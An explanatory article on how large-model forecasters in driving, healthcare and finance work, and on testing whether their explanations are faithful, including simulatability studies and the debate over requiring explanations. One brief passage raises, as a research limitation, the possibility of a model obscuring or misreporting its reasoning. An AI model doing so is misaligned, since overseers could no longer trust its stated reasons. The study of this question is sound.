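# Explaining Large-Model Forecasters in Driving, Healthcare and Finance

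## How large models make forecasts and why they are hard to see into

A forecaster is a model that outputs a statement about the future, such as the probability that a borrower defaults, next week's electricity demand, the illnesses a patient is likely to develop, or the path a car should take over the next few seconds. Traditionally, people built a separate forecaster for each problem and could read the simpler ones line by line. Developers now also train a single neural network on a very large body of text, images, numerical records or medical histories, then apply it to new cases, often without further training. Such pretrained models make forecasts in driving, healthcare and finance, where errors can lead to financial losses or deaths. Nobody can tell why a model gave a particular answer by looking at its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training.

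The models differ a good deal in what goes in and what comes out, and that affects what anyone can hope to explain.

| Forecaster | What goes in | What comes out | Can it write reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | Text, including numbers written as text | Text | Yes |
| Refitted language model | Numerical series turned into vectors, sometimes with a text prompt | Numbers | No |
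| Time-series foundation model | Numerical series | Ranges for future values | No |
| Event-sequence model | Dated events, such as diagnoses | Rates of future events | No |
| Driving vision-language-action model (VLA) | Camera images, recent motion, text | Text and a path | Yes |

### One series, two routes into a language model

A language model is a network trained to continue text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed list, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Someone who wants a forecast about an election or a loan can put the question and the background into the prompt and read the answer. Numerical series suit this text format less well. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) developed a method for handling them, called LLMTime, in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series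 Forecasters*.

Take eight hourly readings of electricity demand, already rescaled so that the high values sit near 1:

0.61, 0.70, 0.82, 0.95, 1.00, 0.93, 0.78, 0.64

LLMTime fixes the number of decimal places (two here) and drops the decimal point. For GPT-3 it also puts a space between digits, so that each digit becomes its own token:

6 1 , 7 0 , 8 2 , 9 5 , 1 0 0 , 9 3 , 7 8 , 6 4

The eight readings are now 24 tokens (17 digits and 7 commas). Without the spaces, GPT-3 splits numbers unevenly. For example, it splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change the whole split. Llama models already give each digit its own token, and adding spaces makes their forecasts worse.

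The model then continues the text. Suppose that, after a further comma, it gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.5 and then, following a 5, gives the digit 2 a probability of 0.2. If the comma that closes the number is certain, the model has put a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 on the next reading being between 0.52 and 0.53. Gruver and colleagues spread that probability evenly over the interval, whose width is 0.01, and get a density of 10. The digit probabilities thus define a full probability distribution over numbers. To make a forecast, they draw around 20 continuations, take the median at each hour as the prediction and use the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Because the model outputs text, the user can also ask it to explain the forecast.

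A refitted language model never sees the digits. Kumavat, Brunner and Flouris (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting*, built one around GPT-2, an early and small language model with 124 million parameters. They first subtract the mean of the training data from each reading and divide by the standard deviation. With a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the electricity series becomes

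−1.27, −0.67, 0.13, 1.00, 1.33, 0.87, −0.13, −1.07

Eight consecutive readings form one patch, p. The system multiplies p by a learned matrix W, with 768 rows and 8 columns, adds a learned constant b, and normalises the result: e = LayerNorm(Wp + b). The result, e, is a list of 768 numbers, the form in which GPT-2 represents a token internally. GPT-2 therefore receives one vector where the text route would give it 24 tokens, and the vector corresponds to no word. A history of 96 readings makes 12 such vectors. At the output, another learned matrix turns the last vector into the next 24, 48 or 96 readings all at once. GPT-2's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only about 197,000 other parameters, 0.16% of the total.

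On an hourly record of electrical transformer oil temperatures, GPT-2 given the data as vectors had 0.386 times the error of a simple rule that repeats the value from one season earlier. When it was given the same numbers as text, it had 3.84 times the rule's error. Both figures come from GPT-2, so they are weak evidence of how a far larger model would do when prompted with digits. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the frozen language model itself contributes to the forecast.

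The refitted model can no longer produce text, because its last step outputs numbers instead of choosing a next word. This is true even when the input includes text. *Time-LLM* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) places a written prompt before the patches. The prompt describes the dataset, the task and statistics such as the trend. The method then discards the part of the output that corresponds to the prompt and converts the rest into numbers.

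### Models of numbers, illnesses and roads

A time-series foundation model does not use language. One current example is *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), which has 120 million parameters, accepts up to 8,192 past time steps and predicts up to 1,024 future ones. It can also take related series alongside the target, including ones whose future is partly known, such as holidays or a weather forecast. For each future hour, it outputs a set of quantiles, ranging from the value that demand has a 1% chance of staying below to the value it has a 99% chance of staying below. Like the refitted GPT-2, it works on patches. The first Chronos model instead divided the range of values into bins and treated each bin as a word, which limits how fine a forecast can be.

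The same architecture can process medical histories as well as load curves. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) modified GPT-2's design and trained the resulting model, Delphi-2M, on the health records of 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large research cohort. The model takes a list of a patient's diagnoses, each with the age at which it first appeared, along with sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. It outputs a daily rate for each of 1,256 disease codes and for death. Sampling the next event and its date from those rates, adding it to the list and repeating the process produces a simulated medical future. Delphi-2M is small for a "large" model, with only 2.2 million parameters, less than a fiftieth of GPT-2's, but that is still far more numbers than a person can follow.

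Driving models are the most elaborate of the five. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) treats the task as a single sequence of camera images, the car's recent motion, reasoning and path, in which each part depends on everything before it. The reasoning is a short text that links a driving decision to its causes in the scene, and the path consists of 64 points a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading. Older driving software had separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, with interfaces that engineers designed by hand and could inspect. An end-to-end model has no such interfaces, which is partly why having it write down its reasons is appealing.

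A separate action part, not the language part, produces the path. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into values for acceleration and curvature. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action part uses the language part's internal states, which cover the images and the car's past motion as well as the written reasoning. Information from the cameras can therefore affect the path without passing through the text. The current version, Alpamayo 2 Super, keeps this division, with 32 billion parameters in the language part and 2 billion in the action part. NVIDIA released it with open weights in August 2026.

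### Two senses of "black box"

People who call these models black boxes may mean that somebody is withholding the internals, or that the internals are unintelligible even to someone with full access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in the first sense, for auditors who can only choose inputs and study outputs. Publishing a model's weights gives people access to the internals but doesn't make them intelligible. Anyone can download Chronos-2, for example, yet it remains opaque. A bank's ten-line scoring rule is intelligible, but it is a black box to applicants if the bank keeps it secret. A commercial language model that users can reach only over the internet is usually a black box in both senses.

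*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains well why these forecasters are hard to interpret. An economist's standard tool, the vector autoregression, forecasts each series as a weighted sum of recent values of all the series. The weights stay fixed once estimated, so an economist can test whether the weights on past interest rates in the inflation equation are all zero, or trace how a shock to one series spreads to the others. (A non-zero weight shows that past rates help to predict inflation, not that changing the rate would change inflation.) All of these forecasters are transformers, which also form weighted sums but recompute the weights from every new input, so there is no fixed coefficient to inspect or test.

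How much an explainer can learn depends on what access the developer gives. With only the model's text output, the explainer can ask for reasons, run the same question many times, and see whether the forecast changes when the input does, for example when a missed payment is added or a diagnosis removed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that querying the finished model is the minimum for a meaningful audit, and that such tests work whatever is inside the model. But an explainer can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the conclusions depend on which ones they thought of. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that an outsider cannot tell the model's behaviour from that of a filter placed around it.

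With access to token probabilities, an explainer can see directly that the digit 5, for example, had a probability of 0.5, rather than estimating it from repeated runs as they would with text alone. They can also measure small shifts in these probabilities when one line of the prompt changes.

Anyone with the weights can inspect everything in the finished model. They can compute the activations, which are the numbers passed between layers for a given input, and the gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads some quantity from the activations, or alter an activation and see how the forecast changes. They can also compute the token probabilities and generate the text, so the three levels of access are nested.

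Training data falls outside that ladder of access. Casper and colleagues class it as outside-the-box access, together with code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An explainer can use it to trace a pattern in the model's behaviour back to the records it was learned from. It also helps check whether a test series was already in the training corpus, which Chen and Wang treat as the main caveat on the scores of pretrained forecasters. It cannot replace access to the model, because the same data can produce many different models depending on other training choices.

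In *Large Models for Time Series and Spatio-Temporal Data*, Jin, Kong and colleagues (2023) make a corresponding distinction between language models whose inner states are public, such as Llama, and those that users can only prompt, such as GPT-4. Refitting requires access to those inner states, so refitted models can be inspected closely, but they cannot write reasons. Many of the models that write reasons most fluently are closed. Open language models that a user simply prompts can both be inspected and write reasons, as can Alpamayo.

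### What a decision tree has that these models lack

*A Survey of Time Series Foundation Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes local explanations, which account for one output, from global explanations, which account for how a model works across all inputs. Suppose a decision tree predicts whether loan applicants will default. Applicants who haven't missed a payment in the past year have a 4% chance of default. Those who have missed one have a 30% chance if their debts exceed half of their income, and a 12% chance otherwise. The local explanation for a 12% prediction is that the applicant missed a payment but doesn't have debts above that threshold. The global explanation is the whole tree, which is small enough to read in full.

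Both are also built-in (ante-hoc) explanations, meaning that the model's structure provides them. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a finished model without changing it, and it is the only kind available for most neural networks. Written reasoning doesn't fit neatly into either category. A driving VLA is designed to produce its reasons before its path, so they resemble a built-in explanation. However, nothing in the VLA's structure guarantees that its text is the computation that gave the answer, as the route through a tree is. Finding out whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output, requires a test.

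### The claim that existing methods carry over

Ye and colleagues also argue that large models, though far more complex than other AI models, are still essentially black boxes, so explanation methods developed for those other models can be adapted to large ones. They name automated driving, healthcare and finance among the fields where a lack of explanations holds back practical use. If they are right, a hospital or a lender could save a lot of work by adapting existing methods.

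Their own review of practice offers little support for the claim. One of its tables lists 17 systems that apply language models to time series and records what the language model does in each: making the prediction, processing other material such as news, generating data, or explaining. Only four are listed as explaining, and in all four the explanation is text that the model wrote on request. Two of these forecast stock prices, one predicts people's movements, and the fourth flags unusual movements, which is not forecasting. In one of the stock systems, ChatGPT's forecasts were worse than those of linear regression, and its explanations covered a narrow range of factors.

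None of the four borrowed its method from conventional AI, since models such as decision trees cannot write explanations of themselves. The closest example of a transfer is TEMPO, a refitted GPT-2. The table marks it "No", apparently because the column counts only explanations that the language model writes. Elsewhere in the survey, however, Ye and colleagues say that TEMPO uses an after-the-fact method, a generalised additive model, which splits the forecast into contributions from the trend, the seasonal pattern and the remainder. They also report one global result, that the attention mechanism in a refitted GPT-2 behaves much like principal component analysis, a statistical technique for compressing data. In 2024, the case for transfer therefore consisted of a general argument, one local example and one theoretical result.

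The general argument is most convincing for methods that only query the model, because they don't use its internals. But these methods still need a list of inputs to vary. In a conventional credit model, the inputs are variables such as income and debt, and an explainer can replace each one with an average value to see its effect. In the text version of the electricity series, the inputs are digits and commas. Deleting the 6 from "6 1" changes the reading to 0.01 instead of removing it, and the forecast will respond to what looks like a near-total collapse in demand. Deleting the comma after "6 1" merges two ordinary readings into one of 61.70. Anyone using these methods must therefore first choose to explain readings rather than tokens, a choice that rarely comes up with a table of loan applicants.

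## What needs explaining, what explains it, and how an explanation is tested

Choosing to explain a forecast in terms of readings rather than tokens settles what the explanation will appeal to. Anyone explaining a forecast must also decide what exactly to explain and what method to use. Writers on explainable AI often conflate these three questions. Ye and colleagues distinguish local from global explanations and built-in from after-the-fact ones. These distinctions concern what is explained and the method, but not what the explanation should appeal to. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into local explainability, which deals with a model's output on a particular task, and mechanistic interpretability, which deals with its inner workings. These two categories overlap, because a researcher can use a model's inner workings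 to explain a particular output.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, blame much of the confusion in the field on researchers who don't make clear what they are explaining. They borrow a clearer scheme from philosophy, in which an explanation has an object (the explanandum), a basis that accounts for it (the explanans) and a link between the two. The link may be a mere association, but people usually want a causal one, in which changing the basis would change the object. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) treats the explanation method as a separate item. When a network classifies a photograph, for example, the classification is the object, an algorithm such as GradCAM is the method, and a heatmap of the important parts of the image is the result.

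### One forecast, seven explanations

An explanation of a forecaster may address a single forecast, the confidence stated with it, a change between two forecasts, an error or a general tendency. It may be based on the inputs, the model's stated reasons, features inside the network or the training data.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A language model reads five news articles and estimates the probability that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. The articles cover falling inflation, a speech in which the bank's governor hinted at a cut, a drop in short-term government bond yields, house prices, and the exchange rate. The model gives a probability of 0.70, with high confidence, and writes that inflation is falling and the governor has hinted at a cut.

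| Object | Basis | Explanation (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast of 0.70 | Inputs | Without the bond article, the forecast is 0.55 |
| The forecast of 0.70 | Stated reasons | Inflation is falling and the governor has hinted at a cut |
| The forecast of 0.70 | Internal features | A feature that responds to text about looser monetary policy is active, and switching it off gives 0.50 |
| The rise from 0.60 last week | Inputs | The governor's speech is new |
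| The stated confidence | Training data | Training examples that cited official statistics usually carried the label "high" |
| The error, if the bank does not cut | Inputs | No article covered the wage figures published that morning |
| A habit of forecasting too many cuts | Training data | Most of the economic news in the training data comes from years of falling rates |

All seven explanations could be true at once. For instance, the bond article may activate the internal feature, and the training data may be why the model has that feature. But they are useful for different questions. A description of the training data doesn't help an analyst who wants to know what has changed since last week.

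Freiesleben and König argue that the choice of explanation should depend on its purpose. They discuss explanations that show a person which change in their details would have altered a decision. If the explanation is meant to help the person get a better result next time, age is useless because they cannot change it. But age may be what they need to see if they want to contest the decision as discriminatory.

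Even with the object and basis fixed, different methods can give different numbers. Removing the bond article and keeping the other four lowers the forecast by 0.15. If the model gives 0.40 with no articles and 0.65 with the bond article alone, adding that article raises the forecast by 0.25. Both figures are correct, because the articles overlap and the effect of each depends on which others are present. Shapley values average each article's effect over all the orders in which the articles could be added.

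### Why the model gives 70%, and why a cut is likely

Yields on short-term bonds fall when traders expect a rate cut. If the model relies on the bond article, "yields have fallen" correctly explains why it gave 0.70, but is a poor explanation of why the bank is likely to cut, because the traders are forecasting the same decision and their trades mostly reflect the cut they expect. Freiesleben and König list a model's prediction and what it predicts as separate things to explain. Readers of forecasts can easily confuse the two, since most care about the event rather than the model itself.

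A forecaster's good track record doesn't show that it reaches its answers in the way that the world does. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe a model that approximates some process in the world and an explanation that approximates the model. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match the outcomes of the process, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measure depends on how the process produces its outcomes, so even perfect scores on both wouldn't show that the model works the same way. Oh and Jin write about models in scientific research, but their argument applies equally to forecasters.

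If the events that a model puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, that reliability is a good reason to believe its next 70% forecast, however the model produced it. A faithful explanation can also suggest a hypothesis about the world. Oh and Jin accept this weaker use, provided someone checks the hypothesis against established theory or independent evidence.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

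*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning and plausible if people find it convincing, and it can be one without being the other. Much later work relies on this distinction.

In the invented example, the model's written reasons are plausible because an economist would accept falling inflation and a hint from the governor as grounds for expecting a cut. But removing the bond article lowers the forecast from 0.70 to 0.55, and the written reasons never mention bonds. They are therefore at best an incomplete account of why the model gave 0.70.

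Any stronger conclusion needs more checks. A language model may give slightly different answers to the same prompt, so the drop has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs. The shorter prompt might itself change the forecast, and replacing the bond article with an irrelevant one of the same length would show whether it does. The two stated reasons may also be true but incomplete, since removing the inflation article might lower the forecast even more. Researchers who remove articles from real news forecasts face the same complications.

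Freiesleben and König similarly distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. For example, falling inflation justifies a high forecast whether or not the model used inflation to make that forecast.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge mistakes for the model's real reasoning. The judge would be more cautious if the explanation were unconvincing.

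People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Measuring how well people do their jobs with explanations doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would trust the more sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't reflect the model's reasoning.

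They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be faithful everywhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. This seems right for the rate-cut forecast, where the model's explanation may have included two true reasons and omitted a third.

### The prediction test

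There is no record of a model's true reasons to compare an explanation with. Researchers can, however, observe what the model does when its input changes. If an explanation correctly describes what the answer depends on, a person who has read it should be better at guessing those changes. The literature calls this property simulatability, and the test for it has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and an explanation accompanies the answer.
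2. The researcher changes the question, for example by removing an article.
3. An observer, either a person or another model, sees the original question, the original answer and the changed question, and guesses the model's new answer.
4. The observer guesses again with the explanation in view.
5. The model answers the changed question, and the researcher measures how much the explanation improved the guess.

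*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, by contrast, the observer guesses the model's answer to the input that the explanation is about. The weakness of forward simulation is that an explanation can give the answer away, for example by ending with "so a cut is likely". *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) describes a correction from 2020 that scores explanations that leak the answer separately from those that don't, then averages the two scores. The correction can fail when a large share of the explanations leak the answer.

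This example applies the counterfactual test to the rate-cut forecast, again with invented numbers. The original forecast is 0.70, and the explanation is the two reasons the model wrote.

| Article removed | Model's new forecast | Guess without the reasons | Guess with the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Governor's speech | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Bond yields | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
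| House prices | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Exchange rate | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The reasons cut the observer's average error by 42%, from 0.076 to 0.044, so the explanation passes on average. But for the bond article, which the explanation's reader most needed to hear about, the error triples from 0.05 to 0.15 because the observer relies on reasons that don't mention bonds.

The test works the same way for any kind of explanation. It can compare a conventional method's list of influential inputs with a paragraph that a language model wrote about itself, so it is useful for checking whether older methods also work for large models.

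### What models' own explanations add

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied the counterfactual test to language models' explanations of their own answers, but it measured only how well observers predicted the models' answers with the explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also measured how well observers predicted the answers without them.

The study tested 18 models from five families (Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3) on questions with two possible answers, drawn from seven datasets. Some questions were close to real forecasts, such as whether an employee will leave soon or whether a patient's breast cancer will recur. Others had little to do with forecasting, such as whether a person in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000, or which group of people a car with failed brakes should hit.

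For the six datasets other than the car dilemmas, the changed question described another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues preferred real records because artificial edits can produce cases that don't occur in the data, such as an executive who earns less than $3,000 a month. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, 7,000 in all, and five language models as observers.

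Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. It is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations remove, after subtracting any new errors that they cause. For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%, so the gain is 0.1026 / 0.2882, or 35.6%.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of errors removed | Cases where all five observers were wrong with the explanation |
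|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Overall, explanations from each of the 18 models reduced the observers' errors, by between 11% and 37%. Within the Qwen 3 family, the reduction rose steadily with model size, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The reduction also varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations clearly increased the observers' errors.

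Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column highly misleading. The label may be a little strong for some of them, because the observers need not have been right without the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men.

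Mayne and colleagues could also test the raw chain of thought for the Qwen 3 models. It helped observers less than the explanation written for the user, perhaps because it was more than five times as long. Readers trying to predict a model's behaviour may therefore do better with a short summary than with the full reasoning.

This doesn't mean the models' answers were correct. Qwen 3 32B had one of the highest gains, yet it was right on only 34% of the questions about employees leaving and 32% of those about breast cancer. Across all the models, explanations of high-confidence answers improved the observers' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for low-confidence answers. But the high-confidence answers were right only 57% of the time, while the low-confidence answers were right 68% of the time. A reader who treated what the observers learned about the models as knowledge about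 patients or employees would often have been wrong.

### How much of the gain comes from the model itself

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped the observers, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide.

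The same figures support a more sceptical reading. In the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors and the substitutes removed 31.7%. Across the five families, the substitutes kept roughly nine-tenths of the gain, even though the models that wrote them were explaining their own answers and had no access to the model under test. These models may reason alike, so a substitute could be faithful to both its writer and the model under test, but most of the gain is still not evidence that a model can report on its own workings.

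Some of the gain from explanations comes from correcting the observers' bias toward predicting a change. When the tested model kept its answer, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases. With the explanation, the range was 12% to 20%. The two observers that predicted best without explanations gained only about 5 points from them, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

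Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already faced the same difficulty in *XForecast*, where they built prediction tests for forecasters that output only numbers. They gave a language model the past series and the forecast and had it write an explanation. GPT-4, acting as the observer, then read the series and the explanation and tried to reproduce the forecast with the LLMTime method. The score was the distance between the two forecasts, on a scale from 0 to 2.

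An explanation written with access to the forecast can simply describe it, so Aksu and colleagues added a second test. GPT-4 turned the explanation into a short program that generated a new series with similar characteristics. The forecaster and the observer each predicted how the new series would continue, with the observer still guided only by the original explanation.

Aksu and colleagues tried this on yearly data with five forecasters, ranging from standard statistical methods to Moirai, a transformer for time series. In the first test, on tourism data, the observer's distance from Moirai's forecasts was 0.666 without an explanation and 0.523 with one. As a control, they also supplied explanations of a random forecast. These reduced the distance to 0.536, achieving about 90% of the improvement that the real explanations did. For ETS, a simpler statistical method, the control explanations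 achieved 45% of the improvement. Aksu and colleagues suggest that both kinds of explanation helped because they had designed the text to assist forecasting by describing trends and seasonal patterns.

Aksu and colleagues also asked people to draw forecasts for 20 series, before and after reading an explanation. Explanations that scored as useful on both tests improved the drawings by 5%, and those that scored as not useful on both made them 11% worse. This is decent evidence that the tests identify explanations that help people, but not that those explanations are faithful, because the explainer was given nothing about the forecaster except one input and one output. Freiesleben and König use almost exactly this set-up as an example of justification being mistaken for explanation.

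The measured benefit of an explanation also depends on the observer. On another dataset, an explanation reduced GPT-4's distance from the forecasts of the neural network DeepAR from 0.467 to 0.137, while Llama 3's distance fell only from 0.190 to 0.183. Aksu and colleagues chose GPT-4 because explanations helped it consistently, but much of its gain reflects how badly it did without them.

Language models can also be poor observers because they can predict a model's outputs without an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested explanations of models that sort texts into classes, such as biographies by profession. They balanced the test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so an observer who always gave the correct class would score 0.5. On several datasets, observers scored above 0.7 with only the class names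 and no explanation. They were apparently solving the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed their guesses very little.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" created a new problem, because the best-scoring explanation was then a dummy that only revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy as a control and using more cases that the tested model gets wrong. The same advice would suit forecasting, where an observer who knows how central banks behave can often guess a model's answer without reading the model's explanation.

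Human observers are slower and more expensive than language models, but results from language models alone are hard to apply to people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both, and each observer guessed the model's behavior before and after seeing the explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

### What the test misses

A person can predict a system's output without knowing how the system works. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers, as people can, although most people don't multiply that way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation leads to the same outputs as the model, from explanatory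 faithfulness, where its steps match the model's internal steps. The prediction test measures only behavioural faithfulness. Using it to establish explanatory faithfulness would require assuming that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption behind several tests of faithfulness, but Craver's example contradicts it.

Suppose someone explains the rate-cut model by saying that it follows the bookmakers' odds. The model's inputs don't include the odds, but odds and bond yields usually move together, so an observer with this explanation would predict the model's output well until a day when bookmakers and bond traders disagreed. The test will reveal the error only if the researcher's changed inputs include such a day. The error may not matter much to someone who only needs to anticipate the model in ordinary conditions, but it matters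 a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model will do in a crisis, when old correlations often break down.

An explanation can also describe a model perfectly without helping a person predict anything. A model's weights are an example, as *Do Models Explain Themselves?* notes. Descriptions of a model's internals can have the same weakness even when they are in plain English. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that describe a model's activations in words. One was based on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a small number of active features. An observer model read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the tested model's behaviour.

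In one case, 26 of 30 attempts by Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. After Karvonen and colleagues renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did. None of the three tools helped the observer predict such effects better than it could from the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions nearly always included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other, so they could be accurate without showing what the answer depended on.

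Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to a model can run the edited prompt instead of predicting the result. An explanation is more useful when it suggests an edit that nobody had thought to try. An analyst who reads that the rate-cut forecast depends on inflation and the governor's speech has no particular reason to remove the bond article. An explanation that suggested removing it would not score any higher on the prediction test for doing so.

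Finally, the gain is an average, and Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models only in settings where the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. It is an open question whether explanations would still help observers predict a model that was obscuring its reasoning.

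## The case for requiring explanations, and the case against

If explanations help people anticipate a model only on average, a hospital or lender could reasonably ask why it should have to provide them. The case for requiring them has four premises:

1. Errors in these uses harm people who cannot undo the harm.
2. A model's good record does not vouch for its next forecast.
3. An explanation lets someone detect, contest or repair an error.
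4. Cheaper safeguards, such as validation, monitoring and calibrated confidence, cannot do the same work.

People can agree that these forecasts need a safeguard but disagree about whether it should be an explanation. Most of the published debate is about medicine, and most of the experiments involve diagnoses or puzzles, so they bear only indirectly on forecasting.

### When errors cannot be undone

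A driving model that misjudges a gap can kill someone within seconds, and a disease that a model fails to predict may be untreatable by the time a doctor finds it. Financial errors are often easier to reverse. A lender can reconsider a refused loan, although a family that lost a house in the meantime may not get it back.

Critics agree that the stakes are high, but the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that high stakes are a reason to want the most accurate system available. A less accurate model leaves some diseases undiagnosed, and he wrote that without good evidence of a compensating benefit, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

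London also gave cases where explanations did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

His criticism applies most directly to rules that would replace an accurate model with a simpler one. An after-the-fact explanation leaves the model unchanged, but *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) points out that requiring such explanations can still reduce accuracy. If regulators approve only models that a simple function can approximate well, developers cannot use the others.

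Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs. They argue that medicine expects different levels of understanding for different tools, and that only specialists may operate radiography machines because the operator has to control how the machines can fail. They also see ignorance of how a treatment works as a problem to solve rather than a standard to copy. The comparison is also weak because a drug's composition stays the same after its trial, while a developer can update a forecaster and a hospital can give it different data.

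The kind of harm also affects which explanations are useful. Someone refused a loan has time to read an explanation and object, but nobody can read one in the half-second before a collision. An explanation that arrives after the collision can only protect other people, so sudden, severe harm is at least as good an argument for testing before deployment as for explaining individual outputs.

### When a good record is not enough

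A model's reliable record is a good reason to believe its next forecast only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it could stop a model from working on new kinds of cases, or stop clinicians from making good decisions with it.

An average can hide a group for which the model works badly. Suppose a model is correct for 950 of 1,000 patients. If 40 of the 1,000 have a rare condition and the model is correct for only 20 of those, it is correct for about 97% of the rest. The overall figure of 95% would mislead a doctor whose next patient has the condition.

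A change in conditions can also make a model's predictions wrong before anyone has updated the model. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health, gave the example of a pandemic in a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

London responds to such worries by proposing to limit each model to the decisions for which testers have validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than the general population. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replied that the network was right about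 the risk of death under the usual care, and would mislead only a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care.

This is a fair defence of the forecast, but also a good argument for explaining the model's general behaviour. A trial that let the network allocate care might have exposed the problem through patients' deaths. Seeing that asthma lowered the score was a quicker and safer way to find it.

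### Do explanations help people catch errors?

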